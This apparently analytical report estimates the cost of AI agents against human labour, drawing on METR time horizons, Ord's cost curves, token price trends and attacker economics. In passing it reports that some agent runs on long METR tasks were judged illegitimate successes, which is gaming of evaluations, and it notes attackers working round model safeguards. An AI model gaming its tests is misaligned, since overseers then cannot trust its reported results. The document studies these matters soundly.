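Companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws, and brokers pay for exploits. These are also payments for results, and the amounts depend heavily on what a flaw is worth to the buyer. Lin and colleagues based their severity weights on bounty programmes, which pay disproportionately more for critical flaws, even though a critical flaw can be easy to find. Only one of the 13 findings made by the top-ranked person in their study was critical.

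A bounty can therefore be far above or below the cost of the labour. Suppose a company pays $500 for a flaw, and ten people each spend two hours looking for it. If only the first to report it gets paid, the winner earns $250 an hour, but the group averages $25 an hour. Comparing an agent's costs with the $500 shows whether running the agent would be profitable if it reports the flaw first, but not whether it is cheaper than a person. The same applies to the $5 million exploit price that Live in the Future compared with a $20 agent run. In the notation used earlier, bounties and exploit prices are closer to V, the value of the result, than to H, the cost of having a person produce it.

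### How well researchers measure people

Estimating what a person would cost for a task takes as much care with the hours as with the wage. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the hours were measured. For most of its longer tasks, METR hired professionals with relevant experience, recorded their screens, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. It kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, after removing failures, attempts at other tasks, and cases such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

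Counting only successful attempts makes people look cheaper than they are. On longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. If the person in the running example succeeded half the time and failures took as long as successes, a correct result would cost $200 instead of $100. METR left the failures out because many of them had little to do with the difficulty of the tasks. Its payment scheme rewarded people for guessing, or for giving up early and moving on to a task where they expected to earn more. Although METR paid for up to eight hours per task, people succeeded only half the time on tasks about an hour and a half long.

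METR also averaged the times of successful attempts with a geometric mean, which suits its purpose of predicting how models perform but understates what the work costs. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, which implies a cost of $200 per person at $100 an hour. A buyer who hires both pays an average of $250.

Many cyber comparisons have no measured times. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) acknowledges that the human times in Peters's earlier study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), relied heavily on AI assistance instead of measurements of professionals. The earlier study also used the time the first team took to solve each exercise in hacking competitions. These times reflect the fastest team, not a typical expert, and a team of five that wins in an hour may have used five hours of labour.

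AISI estimated that an expert would need 14 hours to complete its simulated 32-step attack, which would cost $840 at $60 an hour. The best agent run completed 22 steps, which would take the expert about six hours. The expert's work on those steps would cost about $360 based on the estimated hours, or $578 if the $840 is divided equally among the 32 steps.

Samples of human performance tend to be small, especially for long tasks. AISI calls its human baselines imperfect, and it bases its longer estimates on only six tasks of eight hours or more. A newer cyber study by the research firm Lyptus involved ten professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The ARTEMIS participants each made between 3 and 13 valid findings in similar working time, so a comparison that used only one or two of them could have made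 the human cost look four times higher or lower.

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that machine learning had no agreed way to measure people's performance when comparing them with AI, and proposed one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use, or to explain why there is no human baseline. A cost comparison would also need to include how much participants were paid, what they were paid for, and how long they spent on failed attempts.

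*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for building financial spreadsheets, gives no human success rate because the rate would depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work before grading. That omission is defensible for a benchmark. But the paper does estimate how long a person would need for each task, and anyone who multiplies those times by a wage to get a human cost is assuming that the person's spreadsheet would have passed.

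Familiarity with the code can matter more than any of this. METR gave outside contractors a few real issues from one of its own repositories, and the staff who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, and both solutions were good enough to accept. At $100 an hour, that is about $8 for the maintainer and $135 for the contractor. If an agent's fix cost $40, it would cost less than a third as much as the contractor's and nearly five times as much as the maintainer's.

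Whether to compare an agent with an outside contractor or with someone who already knows the code depends on the argument. An attacker facing an unfamiliar network is like the contractor, so timing outsiders is reasonable for many cyber tasks. An AI laboratory that wants to speed up its own research already employs people who know its code. If it takes the human cost from a benchmark that timed people new to the code, it could overestimate the saving by a factor of several, even if it uses the right salary.

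## Whether agents cost more per hour of human work on longer tasks

Most tasks in the comparisons above take a person minutes or hours, but breaking into a large company or finishing a research project can take weeks. If an agent's cost grows faster than a person's as tasks get longer, a low price for an hour of work is poor evidence of a low price for a month of work. METR has the best data on this, but two analyses of the data reached opposite conclusions.

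### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR has a suite of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it grades them by how long they take a person. In AXRP's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, said that writing a short script to process a small data file takes minutes, while repairing a neural network with scrambled internal data takes about eight hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. The curve falls from near 100% success on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which for GPT-5 was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

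Time horizons are measured in the hours a person would need for a task. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours. Each task is a single piece of work that nobody could easily split, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Dividing the cost of an agent's attempt at a task by the hours a person would need gives a price per hour of human work. (The $18 an hour in the ARTEMIS study is the cost of running the agent for an hour.) In the running example, an attempt at a task that takes a person an hour costs $4, or 4% of the person's $100. The agent keeps its cost advantage if the price per hour of human work stays the same on longer tasks, but if that price rises with task length, the person is cheaper beyond some length.

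### Ord's reading of METR's cost curves

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord asked how this hourly price was changing. Time horizons had grown exponentially for seven years, but over the same period models had become about 4,000 times larger and had come to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If horizons and costs both triple every year, the hourly price stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, each new record horizon is less competitive with human labour than the one before.

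Ord asked METR for its bills, but they were little use for this comparison. To find the best a model can do, METR keeps spending until performance stops improving, and sometimes goes far beyond that point. Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the time horizon each model reaches against the spending allowed per task, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. The human line is nearly straight, because eight hours of an engineer's time cost about eight times as much as one hour. The agents' curves rise and then flatten.

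On such a chart, all points with the same hourly price lie on a straight line of slope 1, because doubling both the spending and the task length leaves that price unchanged. For each model, Ord drew the line of slope 1 that just touches the model's curve. The hourly price is lowest where they touch, and he called this point the model's sweet spot. Suppose an agent can do 15-minute tasks with a budget of $1, two-hour tasks with $4 and four-hour tasks with $40. Its hourly prices are $4, $2 and $10, so the $4 budget is the sweet spot of the three.

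Ord also marked a saturation point on each curve, where spending 10% more lengthens the time horizon by only 1%. He acknowledged that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The saturation point is closer than the sweet spot to METR's published horizons, because those come from the flat part of the curve.

| Worker | Lowest price per human hour | Price further along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its plateau begins |
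| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.40 | |
| GPT-5 | | $13 on 45-minute tasks, $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Software engineer | $120 | |

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly prices at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, an agent that can do a task in principle may cost too much to use until prices come down, and practical use will fall further behind METR's trend.

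Ord acknowledged that his analysis could be wrong in several ways. The chart covers few models, and he didn't fit trend lines or plot the prices against release dates. Some models held back their answers until the budget had almost run out, which distorts their curves. The most serious problem is that METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older and more expensive model, and much of the upward trend depends on these two. Ord thought their curves might be several times too high. If o3's were three times too high, its $350 would fall to about $117, just under the engineer's price. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars and includes more models, still shows longer horizons associated with higher token use, but OpenAI's models are closer to the rest.

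Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, objected to treating a rising cost per task as a sign of declining value. If a new model's eight-hour tasks cost eight times as much as the old model's one-hour tasks, it is as competitive with people as before. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but illustrated the point with invented data. Ord answered that even when a newer model is better at every budget, its sweet spot can still cost more per hour than the older model's.

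Greenblatt also pointed out that METR's curves come from cutting runs off early. An agent given a large budget may leave essential steps until late, and then score badly at a small budget that it could have handled if it had been told the limit. Ord accepted this. The true lowest prices may therefore be below those in the table, by an unknown amount.

### A reply based on individual runs

A reader's comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested testing directly whether costs double faster than horizons do. A 2026 reply to Ord on the forum LessWrong carried out a more detailed version of this test, using METR's public records of individual runs. It divides its estimate of each run's token cost by the human cost of the task given in METR's data. For each model, it then takes the median of this ratio over successful runs on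 tasks close to the model's 50% horizon.

The ratio was about 3% for the leading models and showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among the tasks each model completed, longer ones had lower ratios than shorter ones. The reply attributes this to selection, since the few long tasks that a model completes are probably the cheap ones.

The reply also tests how fast horizons would have grown if buyers had refused to spend more than a fixed share of the human cost. With a cap of 1/32, for example, an agent could spend about $3 on a task that costs $100 when a person does it, and $25 on one that costs $800. The reply fits one curve for the chance that a model completes a task of a given length, and another for the chance that a successful run stays under the cap. Multiplying the two gives the chance of an affordable success, and the affordable horizon is the longest task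 for which this chance is at least 50%. Since 2024 that horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under caps of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 of the human cost, and with no cap. Strict caps exclude some models, so the trend under them depends on fewer points.

The main reason the two analyses disagree so sharply is that Ord calculates an hourly price by dividing a budget by a horizon, and the tasks that determine the budget can be much longer than the horizon. For example, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but it needs a budget of $10 or more per task to reach a 50% horizon in that range on METR's chart. Raising the budget above $10 mostly adds successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours, which shifts the whole fitted curve to the right, including the point where it crosses 50%. In effect, Ord divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of about 1.6 hours.

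This objection seems correct, because a budget is the most an agent may spend on a task, and on most tasks it spends less. By the reply's estimate, a version of Ord's method overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. An error that varies so much could create or hide a trend. With the reply's own estimates of token prices, that method gives only $5 to $59 an hour, which would make every model cheaper than Ord's engineer even before the correction.

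### What a 3% cost ratio leaves out

The main figure in the reply counts only successful runs. Including failures raised the median ratio of agent cost to human cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend heavily on tasks they fail, but barely changed it for most other models. A rough worst case for GPT-5 is that half its attempts fail and every failure uses up a $10 budget. If successful runs cost $1.29 on average, the cost per success including failures is $11.29. An engineer at $120 an hour would charge $180 for a 90-minute task, so the ratio rises from 0.7% to about 6%, which still leaves the agent far cheaper.

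Tasks that an agent never completes matter more. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer who needs all of them done has to give at least a third to a person. Even if each attempt costs only 3% of the human price, the total is at least 36% of what people would charge for all the tasks, before adding the cost of spotting the failures.

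The reply also leaves out the cost of review. Suppose a person reviews every attempt near the 50% horizon, and each review takes a tenth of the time needed to do the task. The cost per success is then (3% + 10%) / 0.5, or 26% of the human price. If an automatic checker passed only correct outputs to the reviewer, the cost would fall to 16%. In both cases, tokens cost less than review. A low token ratio is good evidence that computing costs won't limit the use of agents at these lengths, but much weaker evidence about the full cost.

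The token costs are estimates too. METR's data give only the total number of tokens for each run, so the reply multiplies this by the average of the prices for reading and writing, which assumes that agents do equal amounts of each. For the GPT-4 agent that Fang and colleagues tested, which mostly read, this would give $6.97 an attempt instead of $3.52. For a model that writes long reasoning, it would underestimate the cost. A few runs with known costs suggested that the approximation was reasonable, and an error of a factor of two or three would still leave 3% far below 100%. Differences between scaffolds add further noise.

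Ord commented on a draft of the reply. The reply uses more models, newer ones and the cost of actual runs, so it has the better evidence on the narrower question of whether agents have become less competitive with people at the task lengths they can now handle. But almost all of its evidence comes from tasks that the agents completed, and the price of longer tasks depends on how quickly success rates fall.

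### If the failure rate is constant

The simplest assumption is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this fits METR's early data fairly well. A long task is then like a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and success declines exponentially with length, as in radioactive decay. The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. If t is the task length in human hours, h is the half-life and c is the cost of an attempt per human hour, then

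success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

cost per success, per human hour = c × 2^(t/h)

Suppose success halves with every two hours of task length, and an attempt still costs $4 per human hour. This agent is much more reliable than the one in the running example, since it completes a one-hour task about 71% of the time. Its cost per success is $8 per human hour on a two-hour task, $64 on an eight-hour task and $256 on a twelve-hour task. It exceeds the person's $100 on tasks longer than about 9.3 hours.

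Lower prices have surprisingly little effect in this model. Halving the cost of an attempt to $2 raises the break-even length from 9.3 to 11.3 hours, because each halving adds one half-life, which is two hours here. Doubling the half-life to four hours instead doubles the break-even length to 18.6 hours. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, used the same model with a half-life of five hours, a wage of $150 and an allowance for oversight. In that version, agents would cost half as much as people on eight-hour tasks and over four times as much on 24-hour tasks. A two-week task would cost $124 million with agents and $12,000 with a person.

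A real buyer would split the work up rather than pay that. A twelve-hour task in the first example costs about $3,070 as a single piece. It costs $96 if it is divided into six two-hour pieces and each is retried until it passes a free and perfect checker. This takes twelve attempts on average, and if a person spends 12 minutes on each, the total is $336, well below the $1,200 that a person would charge. Splitting only works when the pieces can be checked separately, and context can be lost at each handover. When Stakenborg allows for that loss, dividing the 24-hour task into four to eight pieces only brings its cost down to between one and two times the human cost.

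### Evidence about the failure rate

Newer analyses of METR's data count against a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, lets the rate change with task length. A k of 1 means the rate is constant, and a lower k means it declines. Every AI model had a k below 1, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and people at about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his constant rate was probably wrong. Agents should therefore do better than he had predicted on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

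The shape of the decline has a very large effect on cost. The table changes only that shape and keeps the two-hour horizon and the $4 attempts. The Weibull column uses a k of 0.6. The logistic column uses the same kind of curve as METR, with a slope chosen for illustration so that the odds of failure double when the task length doubles.

| Task length | Constant rate | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
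| 2 hours | $8 | $8 | $8 |
| 8 hours | $64 | $20 | $20 |
| 12 hours | $256 | $30 | $28 |
| 40 hours | $4.2 million | $262 | $84 |
| Length at which the cost passes $100 | 9.3 hours | 26 hours | 48 hours |

All the figures are costs per success for each hour of human work. With a k of 0.9, the break-even length would be only 11 hours, so it remains very uncertain even within Hamilton's range for leading models. The data also don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven others, because the two curves are nearly identical at the lengths of most of the tasks.

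Hamilton took the declining failure rate as a sign that agents get better as a task goes on. That may be true, but METR's data record whether an agent completed tasks of various lengths, not when it failed. A mixture of tasks could produce the same pattern without any improvement. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It succeeds on 58% of two-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would then imply 12% success on eight-hour tasks, but the agent would succeed on 36%, because most of its successes come from the tasks with the longer half-life.

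METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. If GPT-5 had the same constant failure rate on every task, six runs would all succeed or all fail on no more than about 7% of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. METR found that this happened on about two-thirds of them, so much of GPT-5's failure must come from differences between tasks.

Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming, as METR does, that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the relationship was close to METR's assumption. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Cost trends that include tasks of 2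 to 30 minutes may look better than trends for longer tasks will.

### The longest tasks

Forecasts of autonomous attacks or automated research often concern work that takes a person weeks, and very few tasks in METR's suite approach that length. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, noted that human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for recent horizons, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. If Opus 4.6 had a constant failure rate and cost $4 per human hour, it would remain cheaper than a $100-an-hour person on tasks of up to 25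 hours (about three working days) at the low end of Cotra's interval, or 307 hours (nearly eight working weeks) at the high end.

An error in the human times changes the hourly price by the same factor. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, an agent that appears to cost $40 per human hour might actually cost $17 or $92. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so how fast horizons grow is much more certain than how long they are.

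False positives also make agents look cheaper on long tasks than they are. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. Excluding those runs raises the cost per legitimate success by at least 19%.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving on work that a program can check but were weaker where success is a matter of judgment. One task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Without any successes, the cost per success for work like that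 can't be calculated from these results, however little the attempts cost.

Ord's curves are still relevant to long tasks because they show that one model gains less and less from a bigger budget. METR had seen a similar pattern in earlier tests, where agents fell behind people as budgets grew and tasks got harder. The Decoder reported that this pattern is the basis of METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people catch up with agents. Someone who needs a month-long project done with today's models can't count on paying 3% of the human price. There is more reason to rely on the reply when forecasting next year's costs, since better models have repeatedly made long tasks cheap, but it doesn't include a price for a task several times longer than the current horizon.

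The rewrite of Bun is one example. Its $165,000 token bill, divided by the 6,000 hours three engineers might have worked in a year, comes to $27.50 per human hour. That is about a quarter of the running example's wage, for a job 600 times as long as a ten-hour task, the longest Rein described. The human hours are an estimate, and people mainly hear about rewrites that work. The agents could also check their work against Bun's test suite and split the translation into many separate changes. An intruder who loses access after one mistake, or a researcher who doesn't yet know what a right answer looks like, would find it much harder to divide the work that way.

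## How token prices change, and what they leave out

Forecasts that agents will soon be cheap usually cite falling AI prices. That can refer to four different quantities:

- the price of a token from the newest model
- the price of a fixed level of performance, such as half marks on a set of science questions
- the number of tokens an agent uses on a task
- the total bill for the task

Any of these can rise while another falls. Suppose the $4 attempt in the running example uses 400,000 tokens at $10 per million. If the token price halves but the agent uses three times as many tokens, the attempt costs $6.

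The cost of a task can also diverge from token prices. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported what Anthropic's models cost on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task at its "High" effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5, whose tokens cost half as much, averaged $12.82 at its maximum setting, so a buyer who chose it for its cheaper tokens could have paid almost twice as much for nearly the same score. At its own maximum setting, Fable averaged $44.70, more than six times its cost at "High" for the same token price, and scored lower than at a cheaper setting.

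### Tokens from the newest models

The table compares late-2026 list prices with those of the GPT-4 model that Fang and colleagues used in 2024. The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a September price list from OpenAI, and Google Cloud. The last column gives the cost, at each price, of the average attempt by Fang and colleagues' agent, which read about 347,000 tokens and wrote about 1,700.

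| Model | Reading, per million tokens | Writing, per million tokens | Cost of the 2024 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | $10 | $30 | $3.52 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $2.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $20 | $1.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.71 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.04 |

Token prices for top models have changed little since 2024. Input tokens cost 20% less and output tokens cost a third more. But models can now do more with the same number of tokens, and small models have become cheaper. Haiku's tokens cost an eightieth as much as Fable's.

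Prices moved in both directions during 2026. Fable 5 launched in June at $10 for reading and $50 for writing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable*, and Anthropic charged a fifth less for Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, cost $1.75 and $14, according to veprompts' *OpenAI*, a price-tracking page. By September 2026, OpenAI was charging $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. The price of reading rose nearly sixfold if Astra counts as GPT-5.2's successor, but hardly changed if GPT-6 Sol does.

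Google's price for Gemini 4 Argon doubled on 1 December, when a promotion ended. The promotion had returned half of what customers spent as credits, which brought the price down to $2 and $10. Anyone who fitted a trend to the November price would have mistaken the discount for technical progress.

Prices have fallen more steadily for models of a given class. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the token price halves every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or falls by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. These rates understate how quickly a given ability gets cheaper, because the models in each class also improve. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 81% cheaper than closed models on comparable platforms, according to an April 2026 price index, *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*. At that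 discount, the $4 attempt would cost 76 cents if the open model used as many tokens and succeeded as often.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

The research group Epoch AI measured how quickly a given level of performance gets cheaper. It took scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks, found the cheapest models that later matched each score, and fitted a trend to their prices per token. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For GPT-4's score on graduate-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year.

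The data for that case start with GPT-4 at $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and end with Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, at $0.12 in December 2024. Based on those two prices alone, the price fell by a factor of about 27 a year, so even the rate for that case depends on how it is calculated. The steepest falls were also the most recent, and Epoch AI doubted that they would last.

A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model uses. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *The Price of Progress* by calculating the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model had used by the lowest available token prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost fell for models of equal performance, keeping only models that no earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

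| Benchmark | Annual fall in price | 90% confidence interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| Software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

Software engineering is the closest of the three to what agents do in cyber and AI research, but it has the weakest evidence, with an interval that includes a price rise. Rates also vary widely around the averages. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Using the wrong band to predict the price of a particular task could therefore put the estimate off by a factor of 18 after one year.

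Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much different causes contributed to the fall in prices. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so its price should stay fairly close to the cost of running it. The price of open-weight performance fell about 4.6-fold a year on science and 4.7-fold on mathematics. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices leaves about 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, which the researchers attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. The rest of the 11.7-fold fall in mathematics, a factor of about 2.5, would then come mostly from competition squeezing profit margins. Margins can't shrink forever, so forecasts several years ahead should rely more on the open-weight figures.

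Part of the gain from better algorithms also depends on larger training budgets. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training, for instance by training a small model on a large one's answers (distillation). It cites an estimate that cutting running costs tenfold takes ten to a hundred times as much computing for training. If developers stopped increasing their training budgets, further savings from this source would shrink.

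### Why the best results can cost more each year

The data that show cheaper performance also show that record performance is getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, though their samples contain only five to seven record-holders per benchmark. Each new record can require a larger model or much longer reasoning. If a token becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many tokens, the total cost rises tenfold.

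The share of progress that came from spending more differs by subject. With a fixed cost limit, scores on the science questions improved about half as fast as they did without one. The limit made much less difference in mathematics and software. In mathematics, ten cents bought about the same performance as a dollar had three months before.

Ord had argued that hourly costs were rising at the frontier, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responded by pointing to falling prices. Ord's chart included only models that were among the best available when they came out, so it can't show what the same abilities cost a year later. Epoch AI estimated that this cost falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At those rates, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 to $10,000 after one year and $500 to $2,000 after two.

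Its main example shows how the four trends can differ. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall over eight months is a rate of about fivefold a year for this level of performance.

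Epoch AI also acknowledged that very small models may never have strong general abilities as agents, however well developers train them. It also warned that distilled models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so their prices could overstate how much the price of real work has fallen. Epoch AI no longer considers its earlier measurements ideal evidence, because they omit the longer outputs of reasoning models and are probably vulnerable to benchmark contamination.

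The two positions are compatible, since Ord was pricing the first success at a task and Epoch AI was pricing later repetitions. But a price trend can only start once some model has succeeded, and METR sees some reason to think that new models mainly add results that older ones could hardly have achieved at any price. If no agent has completed a task, there is no starting price to which the rate of decline for fixed performance can be applied.

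### What the list price omits

Caching, which discounts text that a model rereads, can change a bill more than a year of token price cuts does. Fable 5.2 charges $10 per million tokens to store new text for five minutes and 20 cents per million each time it rereads that text. If nine-tenths of the text read in Fang and colleagues' average attempt were repeated, the attempt would cost about 48 cents with Fable instead of $2.84. In the April price index, only about one offer in five included caching, and the average saving on those offers was 66%.

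A bill can fall without any change in the headline price, as happened with Anthropic's previous release, Fable 5.1. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) reports that the only price cut was for rereading stored text, from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens, and that Anthropic said this lowered costs by up to 45%. For a 75% cut to save 45% of a bill, rereading must have made up 60% of it.

People with monthly subscriptions got no such saving, because they don't pay by the token. Some reported that the new model used up their five-hour allowance in as little as 15 to 20 minutes. A subscriber's cost per attempt depends on how many attempts the limit allows and how many of those the subscriber makes. If a $200 plan allows 500 attempts a month, each one costs 40 cents if the subscriber makes all 500 and $4 if they make only 50.

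Other discounts and surcharges depend on timing and size. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all charge half price for batches of work that can wait. This discount suits a large set of separate questions better than an agent that needs each reply before its next step, and Anthropic excludes its hosted agents from it. Fast service from Anthropic or OpenAI costs double. Long prompts can also cost more. With GPT-6.2 Astra, reading costs twice as much and writing one and a half times as much when a request exceeds 272,000 tokens. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much above 100,000 tokens. Each web search adds a cent.

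Tokens aren't a standard unit. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) with Opus 4.7, and it may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. A price of $4 per million new tokens can therefore equal $5.40 per million old ones. The same problem affects comparisons of token prices between companies. Comparing the cost of a finished task avoids it.

A provider's worked example can be a poor guide to the cost of a task. Anthropic illustrates its prices with a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 that uses 65,000 tokens and costs 58 cents, or 43 cents with caching. The same model averaged $12.82 a task on FrontierCode, about 22 times the cost of the uncached session. The example is calculated correctly, but hard tasks can use far more tokens.

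List prices also don't show whether a company is selling below cost. Promotions like Google's and free tiers like the one for Gemini 3.7 Flash make some use cheaper than the provider intends it to stay. If investors are covering part of the cost, prices could rise when they stop. The price of an open-weight model offered by several competing hosts is better evidence of what the computing costs, although hosts can run promotions too.

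### Self-hosting, restricted models and stolen accounts

Running an open-weight model on one's own hardware replaces the token price with the cost of machines, electricity and upkeep. The cost per token then depends mostly on how much of the time the machines are in use. Suppose a rented server costs $20 an hour and can generate 10 million tokens an hour. A million tokens cost $2 if the server is always in use, but $20 if it is in use a tenth of the time, which is the same as Claude Opus 5.5's price for output tokens. Groups with steady work, or that already own suitable machines, gain most from self-hosting. An attacker may also accept a higher price because no provider can read the requests or close the account.

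The strongest closed models may be unavailable to attackers at any list price. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 and costs the same, but Anthropic reserves Mythos for vetted users and gives Fable stronger safeguards against misuse. OpenAI cut Astra's price in November and tightened its cyber safeguards at the same time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). A 20% price cut doesn't make an attack 20% cheaper for someone whose requests the model refuses. They would have to pay for a weaker model or work to get past the safeguards.

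An attacker using a stolen account pays at most the price of the stolen login, while the owner is billed for the tokens. In the running example without review, the attacker's cost per correct result falls from $40 to roughly the price of the access, plus whatever wrong outputs cost. The attacker is limited mainly by how much they can spend before the owner or the provider notices. A $40 charge could easily pass as normal business use, but a search like Anthropic's on OpenBSD, at nearly $20,000, would be much harder to hide. Future price cuts hardly matter to this attacker, except that the same bill would cover more attempts.

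As these cases show, attackers' token costs vary and can be close to zero. Token prices are therefore weak evidence that attackers can't afford an attack. A fall in list prices is also weak evidence that attacks will surge, if the attackers in question never paid those prices.

### Testing "it will soon be cheap"

In the running example, a weak automatic checker is followed by human reviews at $30 each. Each correct result costs $84 in review plus ten times the cost of an attempt. The table shows how this total changes as attempts get cheaper.

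| Cost of an attempt | Cost per correct result without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $40 | $124 |
| $2.00 | $20 | $104 |
| $0.80 | $8 | $92 |
| $0.40 | $4 | $88 |
| Free | $0 | $84 |

Halving the cost of an attempt halves the total for a buyer who skips review, but lowers it by only 16% for one who reviews. With review, the agent becomes cheaper than the person's $100 once an attempt costs less than $1.60, which takes about five to seven months if token prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Further price falls save little, because the remaining $84 is human time.

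A better model helps the careful buyer more than a cheaper one does. If the success rate doubles to 20% while an attempt still costs $4, the cost per correct result is $74. That is lower than it would be with free tokens and a 10% success rate, because the reviewer sees fewer wrong outputs for each correct one. A forecast that extrapolates only the token price leaves out improvements in success rate, and can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

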